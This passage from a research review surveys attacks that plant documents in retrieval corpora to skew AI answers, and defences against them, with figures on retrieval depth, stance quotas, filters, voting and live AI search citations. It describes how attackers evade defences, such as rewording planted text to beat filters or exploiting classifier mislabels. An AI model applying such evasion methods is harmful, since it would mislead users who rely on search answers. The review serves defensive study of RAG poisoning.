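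*ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs of a search agent and found that consecutive searches within a run had an average cosine similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.237 for searches from different runs. On average, 7.6 of the top ten documents were new in the second search, and 3.9 were new from the eighth search onwards. A document that appears in the top ten early is therefore likely to return in later searches, even though the agent changes the wording.

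## Whether reading more documents helps

Most of the attack experiments described so far retrieved five or ten documents, about as many as the attacker had planted. If the planted documents crowd out the others only because k, the number of documents retrieved, is so small, an operator could prevent this by raising k.

### What a greater depth lets in

Raising k never removes a document from the context, so exposure can only rise or stay the same. The added documents' share of the context can rise or fall, depending on whether each extra place goes to an added document or an ordinary one.

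The table shows this for two cases. In the first, five added documents rank 1st through 5th. In the second, four added documents match the question less closely and rank 4th, 6th, 7th and 9th.

| Retrieval depth (k) | Context share, ranks 1 to 5 | Context share, ranks 4, 6, 7 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 20% |
| 50 | 10% | 8% |

Reading ten documents instead of five halves the attacker's share in the first case and doubles it in the second. Once all the attacker's documents have been retrieved, reading more can only reduce that share.

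### Dilution in the attack experiments

*PoisonedRAG* planted five texts per question and varied k, the number of texts retrieved. The attack's success rate stayed high up to k = 5 and declined above that, where nearly all the planted texts were already in the context and the extra places went mostly to ordinary passages. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time at k = 5 and still succeeded 41 per cent of the time at k = 50, even though planted texts then made up only about a tenth of the context.

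The planted texts' share of the context fell by nine tenths, while the success rate fell by a little more than half. One likely reason is that few of the other 45 passages stated the correct answer, since a retriever returns weaker matches once it runs out of good ones. The model that read the passages was PaLM 2, and a newer model might make better use of the helpful ones.

Planting more texts raised the success rate again. To keep the same share of the retrieved documents, an attacker only needs to plant texts in proportion to k, and only once, whereas the operator has to process the longer prompt for every question.

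*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied both the number of passages retrieved (k) and the number planted. Reader models had to decide whether the retrieved evidence supported or refuted a claim, and an attack succeeded if the reader gave the opposite of the true verdict. The test used 100 claims from each of four test sets. Across 11 readers, attacks with five planted passages succeeded 86 per cent of the time at k = 5 and 75 per cent at k = 10. The table shows the results for one of those readers, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the four sets.

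| Planted passages per claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at k = 5 | 50% | 65% | 68% | 70% | 87% |
| Success rate at k = 10 | 53% | 67% | 71% | 73% | 78% |

Doubling the retrieval depth from five passages to ten reduced success only when there were five planted passages, enough to fill the context at k = 5. With one to four, success was two or three points higher at the greater depth. Differences that small could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the additional passages diluted the planted ones. Some planted passages that missed the top five may have reached the top ten, offsetting the effect of the added ordinary passages. For this reader at least, adding genuine evidence to a context that had none seems to have mattered much more than adding to evidence already there.

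### A study of 432 configurations

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested all 432 combinations of seven design choices in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*. They used 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO and retrieved two, three or five passages. The three retrievers were BM25, BGE embeddings and a graph retriever, which follows links between related documents. Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b answered the questions from the retrieved passages. The other two choices were chunk size and chunk overlap, and neither made much difference.

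For each question, the researchers generated a false passage that contained the question and a wrong answer. They planted it in a single database, in one of two databases, or in both. The second database was a copy of the first, so it contained no new evidence.

They then used linear regression to estimate how much each choice changed the results on average. The table shows the five largest effects they reported for each of three measures. A dash marks an effect outside the top five.

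| Change | Exposure | Rank of planted passage | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 instead of 2 | +4.2 points | – | – |
| k = 5 instead of 2 | +9.2 points | 0.8 places lower | – |
| BGE instead of BM25 | −4.0 points | – | −7.3 points |
| Graph retriever instead of BM25 | −17.0 points | 0.5 places lower | −14.3 points |
| MS MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 points | 0.3 places lower | – |
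| A second database | – | 1.7 places lower | −4.4 points |
| Planting in both databases instead of one | – | 1.6 places higher | +6.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | – | – | +16.9 points |

Retrieving more passages raised exposure to the planted passage, as it must unless that passage is already in the context. The average effect of depth on the success rate was not among the five largest effects, so it was smaller than 4.4 points in either direction. The choice of reader had a much larger effect. However, the effect of depth varied with the question set and retriever, and this three-way interaction was among the strongest. With weaker retrieval, greater depth often increased the attack's success. Readers also abstained less often with more passages, by 5.4 points at k = 5 compared with k = 2.

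The effect of depth on rank comes partly from how rank is measured. Pereira and colleagues recorded the planted passage's position among the retrieved passages, so when only two are retrieved, it can rank no lower than second.

The second database is more informative. It is a clean copy of the first, so if the system merges the two sets of results by score, every ordinary passage appears twice, and a planted passage with two ordinary ones above it drops from third place to fifth. Planting the passage in both databases almost cancels this effect. The clean copy lowers the planted passage's rank only by adding duplicates. A second source with different evidence might improve the answer more, but the study did not test one.

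### Why both findings hold

Retrieving more documents can increase exposure to planted text or dilute its influence, depending on the range of k. Pereira and colleagues stopped at k = 5, where an extra place could still admit a planted passage that had just missed the cut. In *PoisonedRAG*, the planted texts' influence declined beyond k = 5, after almost all of them had been retrieved.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) tested this with five planted documents. A reranker ordered 100 candidates and passed between one and ten of them to Llama 3 8B. The success rate rose as the model received more documents, peaked at around three to five, and then fell.

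A small k therefore causes the most extreme crowding out, in which five documents displace every opposing one. It does not explain all of their influence, because a persuasive document can remain nearly as effective in a large context, as Zhurekbay and colleagues found for their denial text.

### What extra documents cost the reader

Reading more documents could still be worthwhile if it improves ordinary answers, but the evidence on that seems to conflict. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total context length and the position of the relevant information constant. More documents lowered performance by up to 20 per cent for most models, although Qwen2 was unaffected. Adding documents can therefore reduce performance even when the context does not get longer.

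Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave 11 models between 5 and 100 retrieved Wikipedia passages for each of 1,500 questions, and most models generally became more accurate as the number of passages increased. They suggest adding documents up to the model's input limit, if the budget allows.

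Levy and colleagues held the relevant information fixed, so extra documents could only distract. In the test by Cao and colleagues, a deeper search could also find an answer that a shallower one had missed. On average, the benefit of finding more answers evidently outweighed the distraction, but the passages came from Wikipedia and included no planted text.

The average also doesn't show losses on individual questions. Cao and colleagues checked whether each answer was at least as good as the same model's answers at every smaller depth. All 11 models passed this test more than 80 per cent of the time, but in the remaining cases extra documents had made the answer worse. Mistral Large and GPT-4o would each have gained much more from extra documents if they could always have kept their best answer from the depths tried so far.

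Retrieving more documents can also interfere with other defences. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) tested a detector for planted text when five planted documents were among 5, 10 or 20 retrieved ones. Its detection rate rose from 88 to 99 per cent, but its false-alarm rate rose from 13 to 85 per cent, and the time per question rose from about 4 seconds to 50.

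### Letting the system choose the depth

Reading more documents helps with some questions and hurts with others, so it makes sense to vary the number read, k. Some methods set k from the pattern of retrieval scores, which means documents added to the corpus can also influence k.

The largest-drop rule from Taguchi and colleagues cuts the ranked list at the largest drop in score, then keeps five extra documents. Suppose the health library's best five chunks again score from 0.71 down to 0.62, and someone adds five that score 0.80. If the drop from 0.80 to 0.71 is the largest, the rule cuts right after the added documents. The library's chunks are then included only because of the five extra places, and the added documents have a context share of 50 per cent.

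Song and colleagues instead look for the point in the ranking where the remaining scores resemble background noise. They assume that relevant documents dominate the ranks above that point. Closely matched false documents would violate this assumption, but the method might still keep the documents that oppose them, because those also score well above the noise.

*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) trains a small network to choose a band of similarity scores with both an upper and a lower limit. The band can leave out the highest scores, which might exclude some planted documents or, equally, a leaflet that answers the question exactly.

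Xia sets the depth by the type of question. The system groups past questions into clusters, estimates how many documents each cluster needs, and retrieves that number for new questions of the same kind. In a live comparison, this raised F1, a measure of answer quality, by 36.64 per cent. It also used up to 14 per cent fewer tokens on easy clusters without losing accuracy, and found up to about 17 per cent more treatments on difficult ones. Documents added later can't change the depth unless the operator recalculates it. But short factual questions, which most attacks target, would probably count as easy and get a small k, so an attacker would need fewer documents to fill it.

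A depth chosen from past questions may also stop suiting a corpus as it changes. Zhang (2026), in *Exact Adaptive Hybrid Retrieval Without Fixed Top-L Cutoffs*, found this for a related setting, the number of results a hybrid search system takes from each ranking before merging them. A number chosen using an early collection of COVID-19 papers did not carry over reliably to other questions as the collection grew from 51,045 papers to 191,175.

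### Searching several times

An agent can also read more by searching again. Unlike a larger k, a new search can reach documents that ranked very low for the first query, provided the agent changes what it is looking for.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, compared single and repeated searching on shopping questions. They added 770 pages promoting invented brands to 72,039 real web pages, so the added pages made up about 1 per cent of the corpus. One version of the system searched once, gave the model the top pages and required an answer. The other let the model search and open pages for up to ten rounds. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B both recommended invented brands less often when they could keep searching, even on questions where they encountered those brands under both systems.

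However, the models became only slightly better, if at all, at recognising why the evidence was unreliable. The agent also saw titles first and chose which pages to open, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of searching more. Even with searching, the ten agents recommended an invented brand in 27 to 69 per cent of the runs in which it appeared, depending on the model and on how elaborate the supporting pages were.

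One reason may be that the agents rarely searched for independent evidence about a suspicious brand. They searched for it and then opened a new, genuine page in only about 2 per cent of those runs. A prompt warning them about manipulated pages raised this to 17 per cent. The warning also led them to make an average of 1.8 more searches or page visits per question and use 24.5 per cent more tokens.

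Repeated searches widen the evidence, but *ITER* found that each one tends to add fewer new documents. In the runs it analysed, 54.9 per cent of the documents that agents opened came back in a later search, and 70.1 per cent of those reappearances were in the top three results.

Sometimes an agent's repeated searches return mostly the same documents. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a run in which twelve searches returned 60 results but only 28 different documents, and missed the two most important parts of the question, although the agent had reworded its queries substantially. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), agents that repeated nearly identical queries more often were less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.83. That correlation is based on only six agents, so it is weak evidence about cause. The most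 accurate agent used 10.6 rounds of searching per question, while three others used 27 to 32.

Forcing an agent to keep searching helps in a minority of cases. *Harness-Search* (2026) uses a second model to reject answers that seem premature. In 1,667 of these rejections, the agent had not yet found all the documents that supported the correct answer. When it searched further, it found at least one of the missing documents in 347 of those cases, or about a fifth.

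Search tools can also leave out results the agent has already seen. To collect training data, *ITER* retrieved 100 candidates for each search, removed those the agent had seen, and showed the best ten that remained. The agent could still open earlier results from a separate list. With a tool like this, five planted documents could take at most five of the 30 places in three searches, whereas an ordinary tool might return all five each time. *ITER* built its tool to improve search rather than resist attacks, so the tool's effect on planted documents is untested.

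*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that agents may also return to the same sources when they answer different questions on a topic. A single altered comment on one of those pages can therefore affect the answers to many related questions.

### A test that could separate the effects

None of these experiments varies depth, the number of planted documents and local density together. A suitable test could use depths of 5, 10, 20 and 50, with 1, 5, 10 or 20 planted documents and 0, 5 or 30 correct ones per question, giving 48 combinations for each reader. The readers should include the strongest current models, and some runs should keep total context length fixed to separate its effect from that of the number of documents.

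The results would distinguish between three explanations. If the attack's success depends on the planted documents' share of the context, 5 planted documents among 10 should succeed about as often as 10 among 20. If their number matters more, 5 among 10 should succeed about as often as 5 among 20. If dilution works mainly by adding documents with correct answers, retrieving more documents should reduce the attack's success when the corpus contains 5 or 30 correct documents, and make little difference when it contains none.

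## Whether other selection rules prevent crowding out

An operator can also keep the number of retrieved documents small and change how the system selects them. This would help little if crowding out happens mainly because so few documents can be retrieved, but if it happens because the retriever selects by similarity alone, a better rule might prevent it even when the system retrieves only five documents.

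*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this most clearly. It always gives the reader five documents and varies how the system chooses them.

### True documents from one side

The test used 210 contested questions, five on each of 42 topics, such as standardised testing and over-the-counter birth control. The corpus contained 51,898 background documents from Natural Questions, plus human-written arguments for and against each proposal and neutral Wikipedia passages. Yang and colleagues added two, four, five or seven short documents per topic. The added documents all supported the proposal in half the runs and all opposed it in the other half.

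A language model wrote the added documents from real sources. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents, and after review they judged every factual claim in them to be supported. Fact-checking would therefore provide no grounds for rejecting these documents.

Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from the top five documents. GPT-5-mini then labelled the answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The *stance score* is the average of these values, leaving out refusals and blocked answers:

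stance score = (supporting answers − opposing answers) / all labelled answers

A score of +0.373 means that about 37 more answers per 100 supported the proposal than opposed it. A score near zero can mean that most answers were balanced, or that one-sided answers cancelled out. With nothing added, the score was +0.043.

| Documents added per topic | Poisoning share | Score, supporting documents added | Score, opposing documents added |
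|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

At the highest level, seven documents per topic moved the score by 0.33 in one direction and 0.37 in the other.

The "poisoning share" is the number of added documents on each topic divided by the number of documents that argue either side, including the added ones, averaged over the 42 topics. It excludes neutral passages and all background documents. At the highest level, the 294 added documents made up only about half a per cent of the whole corpus.

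At the highest level, the added documents took an average of 1.74 of the five places in the context when they supported the proposal and 1.42 when they opposed it. They shifted many answers with only about a third of the places, whereas the added documents in *PoisonedRAG* had filled the context.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test at that level with four other readers. The "defended" columns show scores when the system also used the selection rule and warning described below.

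| Reader | Supporting documents added | Same, defended | Opposing documents added | Same, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | +0.063 | −0.424 | −0.034 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | +0.045 | −0.095 | +0.019 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | +0.053 | −0.353 | −0.005 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | +0.058 | −0.314 | +0.043 |

The added documents moved every model in the expected direction, though Gemma moved much less when the documents opposed the proposal. The prompt probably increased the effect, because it told the models to use only the retrieved documents and not to refuse. A system that lets the model draw on its own knowledge might show smaller shifts.

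### Reserving places for each side

The selection rule is a quota of two supporting documents, two opposing documents and one neutral document:

1. The retriever ranks the 50 closest documents.
2. A small classifier labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral.
3. The system takes the highest-ranked documents of each kind until the quota is full.
4. If one kind is short, the system looks for more of it down to rank 50.
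5. If places are still empty, it fills them in rank order.

Yang and colleagues also tried warning the reader in the prompt that one position might be over-represented and asking it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. The table compares these methods and two others when seven documents are added per topic.

| How the five documents were chosen | Score, supporting added | Score, opposing added | Added documents in context, supporting / opposing |
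|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | +0.373 | −0.325 | 1.74 / 1.42 |
| Top five, with warning | +0.256 | −0.291 | 1.74 / 1.42 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 | 1.27 / 1.15 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | +0.197 | −0.148 | 1.05 / 0.90 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 | 1.18 / 0.99 |
| Quota, with warning | +0.024 | +0.019 | 1.18 / 0.99 |

The quota alone removed more than half of the skew in one direction and nearly all of it in the other, even though the number of places stayed at five. So for these questions, most of the skew came from how the system filled the places. The warning alone did much less because it could not supply the missing arguments. It worked better with the quota, when the reader had both sides.

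The quota did not prevent crowding out within a side. When the added documents supported the proposal, an average of 1.18 of them still reached the context, probably in most cases by displacing a human-written document from one of the two supporting places. The rule limits how many places a side can hold, so it does not need to detect planted documents.

The method also added little time in this test. Labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5 per cent of the time the reader needed to write an answer. When no documents were planted, the quota and warning together raised ratings of how well answers covered the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, and accuracy ratings barely changed.

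### Why varied wording does not mean varied sides

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) is an older rule for avoiding repetition. It picks documents one at a time, and each time takes the one with the highest value of

λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

Here sim(d, q) is the document's similarity to the query, and max sim(d, s) is its similarity to the closest document already chosen. λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the weight of relevance relative to novelty. Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

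MMR can pick two documents from the same side, as in this invented example from the health library. Suppose it has already chosen a post saying that magnets reduced pain in a trial. One candidate supports magnets because they are cheap and have no side effects. The other says the trial found no reduction in pain.

| Candidate | Similarity to query | Similarity to chosen post | MMR value |
|---|---|---|---|
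| Magnets are cheap and safe | 0.74 | 0.55 | +0.095 |
| The trial found no benefit | 0.76 | 0.85 | −0.045 |

MMR selects the document about cost and safety over the direct rebuttal because the rebuttal covers the same subject in much the same words as the post it contradicts.

No two added documents in the experiment had a cosine similarity above 0.95, so a filter for near-copies would have kept them all. MMR selected slightly fewer added documents than the quota did, but it still left a clear skew of −0.148 when those documents opposed the proposal. MMR doesn't limit the total number of documents on one side, which can include human-written documents as well as added ones. When the added documents supported the proposal, the difference between MMR and the quota was small enough that it could be due to chance.

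Sung and colleagues tested MMR against planted documents that contained the whole query. MMR left exposure unchanged on both SciFact and NFCorpus. It always selects the highest-ranked document first, so it cannot exclude a planted document that ranks at the top. Ranking quality (nDCG@10) rose only from 0.183 to 0.234 on SciFact and from 0.160 to 0.164 on NFCorpus.

### Rejecting documents that repeat the question

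An overlap filter targets the most obvious sign of a planted document, its repetition of the query. Sung and colleagues calculated how much of the query's wording each document contained, giving rare words more weight, and rejected documents that scored above a threshold.

At a threshold of 95 per cent, the filter removed every planted document that contained the full query. With nothing planted, it lowered nDCG@10 slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but on NFCorpus, which has short queries, it halved the score from 0.267 to 0.134. For the search "magnets back pain", for example, the filter would reject a leaflet called "Do magnets help back pain?"

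A planted document that uses only part of the query is harder to remove. When the planted documents contained four of the query's words, the same threshold left exposure at 78 per cent on SciFact and 22 per cent on NFCorpus. Lowering the threshold to 40 per cent cut exposure to 5 per cent or less, but also cut ordinary ranking quality to below 0.1 on both collections.

The similarity filter in *CamoDocs* did much less damage, so the amount of damage depends on how people phrase their queries and what the collection contains.

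### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG, the voting method mentioned earlier, has the model answer separately from each group of passages, so a planted passage can change only its own group's answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes two ways to combine the answers. One collects keywords from the answers, keeps those that appear in enough of them, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords it kept.

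How well this works depends on how many of the groups contain planted passages:

- With one planted document per question, it reduced the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions from 56 to 2 per cent, as Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, report.
- With five planted documents among 50 retrieved ones, Munir and colleagues found that a simplified version cut the rate from 67 to 2 per cent. In a smaller repeat with 30 questions, the rate was 7 to 17 per cent, depending on the settings.
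- With five planted documents and only five places, it barely helped. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, measured a fall from 64 to 58 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B.

Voting therefore needs the planted documents to be a minority of those retrieved, which crowding out prevents.

It also makes ordinary answers worse when they depend on combining several passages, or when keywords lose important details. In tests by Zheng and colleagues with nothing planted, GPT-3.5's exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 59 to 48 per cent. The method is also slow, taking about 13 seconds per question compared with about one second for their filter.

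### Preferring sources with a better record

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) combines separate answers with a measure of reliability. The reader model answers from each document alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents.

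For example, suppose the system retrieves five documents. Documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent with one another, and so are documents 1, 2 and 5. The system keeps documents 1, 2 and 3, and the reader writes the final answer from them.

Shen and colleagues tested this with ten retrieved documents, one of which contained an instruction to give a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions was 67 per cent with no attack. When that document ranked first, accuracy fell to 31 per cent, and ReliabilityRAG raised it to 60 per cent. When the document ranked tenth, ReliabilityRAG raised accuracy from 41 to 65 per cent.

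Their mathematical guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the retrieved documents are corrupt and that the contradiction checker makes few errors. The first assumption fails when five of the ten documents in the context are planted. The guarantee also becomes strong only as the number of documents grows.

The method treats rank as evidence of reliability. Shen and colleagues defend this for web search because developers have spent decades improving how search engines demote manipulative pages. In a private library that ranks by similarity alone, a high rank shows only that a document closely matches the question.

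Their version for larger sets draws many small samples from 50 documents, and each document is 10 per cent less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. If five planted documents took the top five places, they would make up 10 per cent of the documents but receive 41 per cent of the draws, and about 65 per cent of samples of two would contain at least one of them. The method can also use a weight based on something other than similarity, such as citations or links from established sites, which would avoid this problem.

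Keeping the largest consistent set of documents could also remove a legitimate minority view on a contested question. If three documents supported a proposal and two opposed it, the method would probably discard the two, whereas a quota would keep them.

### Treating similarity as a warning sign

Planted documents often resemble one another because the same person or program wrote them for the same purpose. *TrustRAG* (2025) sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters by their embeddings, looks for a tight group of near-copies to remove, and compares the remaining documents with the model's own knowledge. In tests by Wei and colleagues, attacks using five documents in the style of *PoisonedRAG* succeeded against GPT-4o 95 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, and none succeeded when the system used TrustRAG.

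GRADA relies on similarity in the opposite way. Zheng and colleagues assume that a planted document resembles the query but not the genuine documents. The system retrieves ten documents and links each pair with a weight of

max(sim(i, j) − α × (sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)), 0)

The first term is the similarity between the two documents. The second lowers the weight if both closely resemble the query, and α sets by how much. Each document then repeatedly passes part of its score to the documents it is linked to, much as web pages do in Google's PageRank algorithm. The system keeps the five documents with the highest final scores.

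With one planted document per question, GRADA cut the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 from 56 to 3 per cent on Natural Questions. But on HotpotQA, it lowered accuracy from 64 to 50 per cent when no documents were planted, probably because HotpotQA questions need documents on different subjects, which do not resemble one another.

Zheng and colleagues planted only one document because they expected a separate step to merge near-copies first. Without that step, several planted documents could raise one another's scores, and the researchers acknowledge that the method weakens as the number of planted documents grows. TrustRAG's clustering has the opposite weakness, since a single planted document has no near-copies to be grouped with.

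Honest documents can also agree. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* describes a method that raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across several documents. Its false-alarm rate was 13 per cent on ordinary results but 39 per cent on 17 sets in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. Such a filter may therefore flag the documents that an operator adds to protect a topic.

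Neither TrustRAG nor GRADA is designed for the documents that Yang and colleagues added, which were true, varied in wording and on the same subject as the genuine ones. Yang and colleagues argue that both methods could miss them, but did not test this.

### Searching again for each possible answer

The methods described so far mostly choose among documents that the first search returned. If planted documents fill every place in its results, such a method has no other documents to choose from.

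ShieldRAG first removes documents that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question, then has the reader model answer from each remaining document alone. For each answer, it writes a new query and searches the corpus again, leaving out the documents that produced those answers. The reader model removes unsupported claims from the new evidence and combines the rest with what it learned in training.

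Wei and colleagues tested it with a mix of documents from three attacks. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, with five documents retrieved in the first search.

| System | Success, 1 planted | Success, 3 planted | Success, 5 planted | Accuracy, none planted | Accuracy, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 22% | 41% | 64% | 79% | 30% |
| RobustRAG | 15% | 40% | 58% | 56% | 29% |
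| TrustRAG | 3% | 7% | 13% | 76% | 68% |
| ShieldRAG | 3% | 5% | 5% | 87% | 77% |

Without any documents, the same model answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly, more than any of the systems did with five planted documents. A defence can therefore score well by making the model rely on what it learned in training, but training knowledge doesn't help with private or recent information.

Part of ShieldRAG's benefit seems to come from the new evidence. When Wei and colleagues removed the step that asks the model for its own knowledge, accuracy with five planted documents fell to 68 per cent and attack success rose to 14 per cent, but both were still far better than with plain RAG. However, the second search returned at least one planted document for 58 per cent of questions. This rose to 96 per cent when the system could reuse documents from the first round.

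An attacker who knows the method can also weaken it. On HotpotQA, up to ten rewrites aimed at ShieldRAG's word filter raised the attack's success rate from 20 to 27 per cent.

TRIS, from Munir and colleagues, retrieves 50 documents and applies up to three filters. The first embeds the documents with a different model, groups them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second then rejects documents whose opening words repeat the question. If those two filters disagree, a language model can check each document against its own knowledge.

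With five planted documents per question, the first two filters cut the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions from 67 to 3 per cent. The check for repeated questions alone cut it to 4 per cent. Rewording the question inside the planted documents evaded this check almost completely, and nearly all of the documents still reached the top 50. The attack then succeeded 32 per cent of the time with the first two filters and 15 per cent with the third, which added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

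TRIS also needs to retrieve a large pool of documents. When it retrieved only five, the attack succeeded 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable clustering of so few documents. Another likely reason is that TRIS returns the unfiltered documents if its filters reject everything, which could easily happen when all five are planted.

### What a quota needs

Yang and colleagues tested their quota under favourable conditions. Each topic had, on average, about 35 human-written documents arguing one side or the other, plus neutral passages the researchers had collected separately. The system still could not fill the quota in 10 of 420 cases, each time because it found no neutral document. On the question about over-the-counter birth control, it used a third supporting document instead, and the answer still favoured the proposal.

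A missing side would matter more than a missing neutral passage. If no opposing document ranks in the top 50, the rule fills the empty places by rank, and the planted documents can take them. But the rule makes it harder to outrank every opposing document. If two opposing documents would otherwise rank first and second, five higher-scoring documents would keep both out of a plain top five, while keeping both out of the top 50 would take 50.

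The quota also depends on correct labels. The classifier correctly labelled about 90 per cent of the added documents, and in most of its errors it confused support with opposition. For 23 to 30 per cent of questions at the highest level of poisoning, at least one of the five chosen documents had the wrong label.

One question was whether people prefer digital voting methods. Two planted documents supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled them as opposing. The reader received four supporting documents and none opposing, and the number of planted documents rose from three to four. Errors like these did not clearly weaken the complete method on average, but someone who knew how the classifier worked could write documents to exploit them.

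A more basic problem is that many questions do not have two sides with comparable evidence. In the health library, 400 chunks say that magnets do not relieve back pain. Suppose two forum posts, ranked 30th and 45th, say that they do. A plain top-five search would leave out both posts. Under the quota, the search would continue down the list for supporting documents and give the posts two of the five places, as many as the 400 chunks get.

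The quota thus lowers the score that a document supporting a minority view needs to be selected, from that of the fifth-ranked document to that of the 50th. In the earlier idealised example with a million documents, the required score would fall from about 0.66 to 0.61. The quota would therefore be easier to exploit than an ordinary search for someone who only wanted to make a settled question look disputed.

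Yang and colleagues tested only contested questions, so their results do not measure this harm. An operator could apply the quota only to contested questions, but the system would have to identify them and could make mistakes. Dividing the places in proportion to the number of documents on each side would avoid giving two posts the same weight as 400 chunks, but it would also reward anyone who added documents in bulk.

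### Limits on each source

A limit on the number of documents from any one source would not require judging which side each document takes. If k is 5 and each author can have only one document in the context, five posts by one person can fill only one of the five places. Search systems that store each document's author or website could easily apply such a limit.

A limit per source would fail, however, when one person writes under several names. If the context holds k documents and each source can supply at most c, then k/c sources (rounded up) are enough to fill it. With a limit of one document per author, someone trying to fill a five-document context would need five accounts instead of five posts, which may take almost no extra effort on an open forum. A limit of one document per website would stop those accounts from filling the context, but it would also make unrelated people on the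 same forum compete for one place.

The limit could also exclude good evidence. In a company's manuals or a health service's library, one publisher may have written nearly every reliable document, including all of the best five.

The experiments with RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and the stance quota did not test such limits, so the effect of these limits on crowding out is unmeasured. The limits would probably work best where new sources are hard to create, such as in a library that verifies its contributors. On the open web, an operator could combine them with the reliability weights that Shen and colleagues propose, so that five new sites would not automatically count as much as five established ones. However, this would also make honest new sources less likely to be read.

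## Whether it happens in live AI search

In most experiments so far, researchers put their documents into a collection that the system was certain to search. Outsiders can't do that with AI search products such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which search the open web. Whether the laboratory results carry over to these products depends partly on steps those experiments left out.

### What a live search adds

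A page cannot compete until a search engine has discovered and indexed it, however closely it matches a question. The AI tool usually rewrites the user's question before searching, and the engine ranks pages by their similarity to the query and other factors, such as how many other sites link to them. The model then chooses which of the retrieved pages to use and cite, and may add things it learned in training.

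Any of these steps could stop a planted page. They could also help one, if it appears on a site the engine already favours.

### Ninety days of citations

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same commercial questions every day for 90 days to find out which pages AI search cites. The main set had 651 questions about home internet in the United States, and a smaller set had 55 about business software for architecture and engineering firms. Together they produced 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations.

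Many companies sell advice on earning such citations, a trade known as *generative engine optimisation* (GEO). They often recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions, a summary box or details about the author. Across websites, pages with a question block had 18 per cent more citations than pages without one. The advantage disappeared when Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website. The most-cited websites use these blocks more often, but they are cited more for other reasons.

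How well a page matched the questions still predicted its citations when pages were compared within the same website. A page whose best paragraph matched a question one standard deviation more closely had 15.5 per cent more citations. Matching mattered far more for whether a page was cited at all. Among the internet providers' own pages, the same improvement multiplied the odds of ever being cited by 11.9.

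Chen and Koudas sent the 651 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini 13 more times, through programming interfaces that show each model's searches. ChatGPT's interface also returned a ranked list of the pages it found. ChatGPT retrieved an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 pages it cited were on its retrieved lists. It cited 44 per cent of the pages ranked first, 12 per cent of those ranked sixth to tenth and 3.5 per cent of those ranked 11th to 20th.

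Part of this pattern comes from the order in which the model reads the sources. In a separate test with eight sources and no live search, ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60 per cent of answers when that source came first and 43 per cent when it came last. Order made no difference to Gemini's model.

How often ChatGPT retrieved a page in these replays explained 32 per cent of the variation in citations between pages on the same website, while all the page properties together explained 2.8 per cent. Retrieval was bound to predict citations better because it comes just before citation, but it is more surprising that the page properties explain so little. A page's similarity to ChatGPT's own queries was only weakly correlated with its rank (0.20), perhaps partly because all the pages on the list had already passed a first selection. Chen and Koudas conclude that the ranking also reflects signals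 they could not observe.

The results also varied when the researchers asked the same question twice on one day. ChatGPT's searches overlapped by only 2.7 per cent and its cited pages by 15 per cent, so a page cited in one answer may be missing from the next. A high rank in ordinary search does not guarantee a place either, since 97 per cent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were outside Google's top 50 for the same searches.

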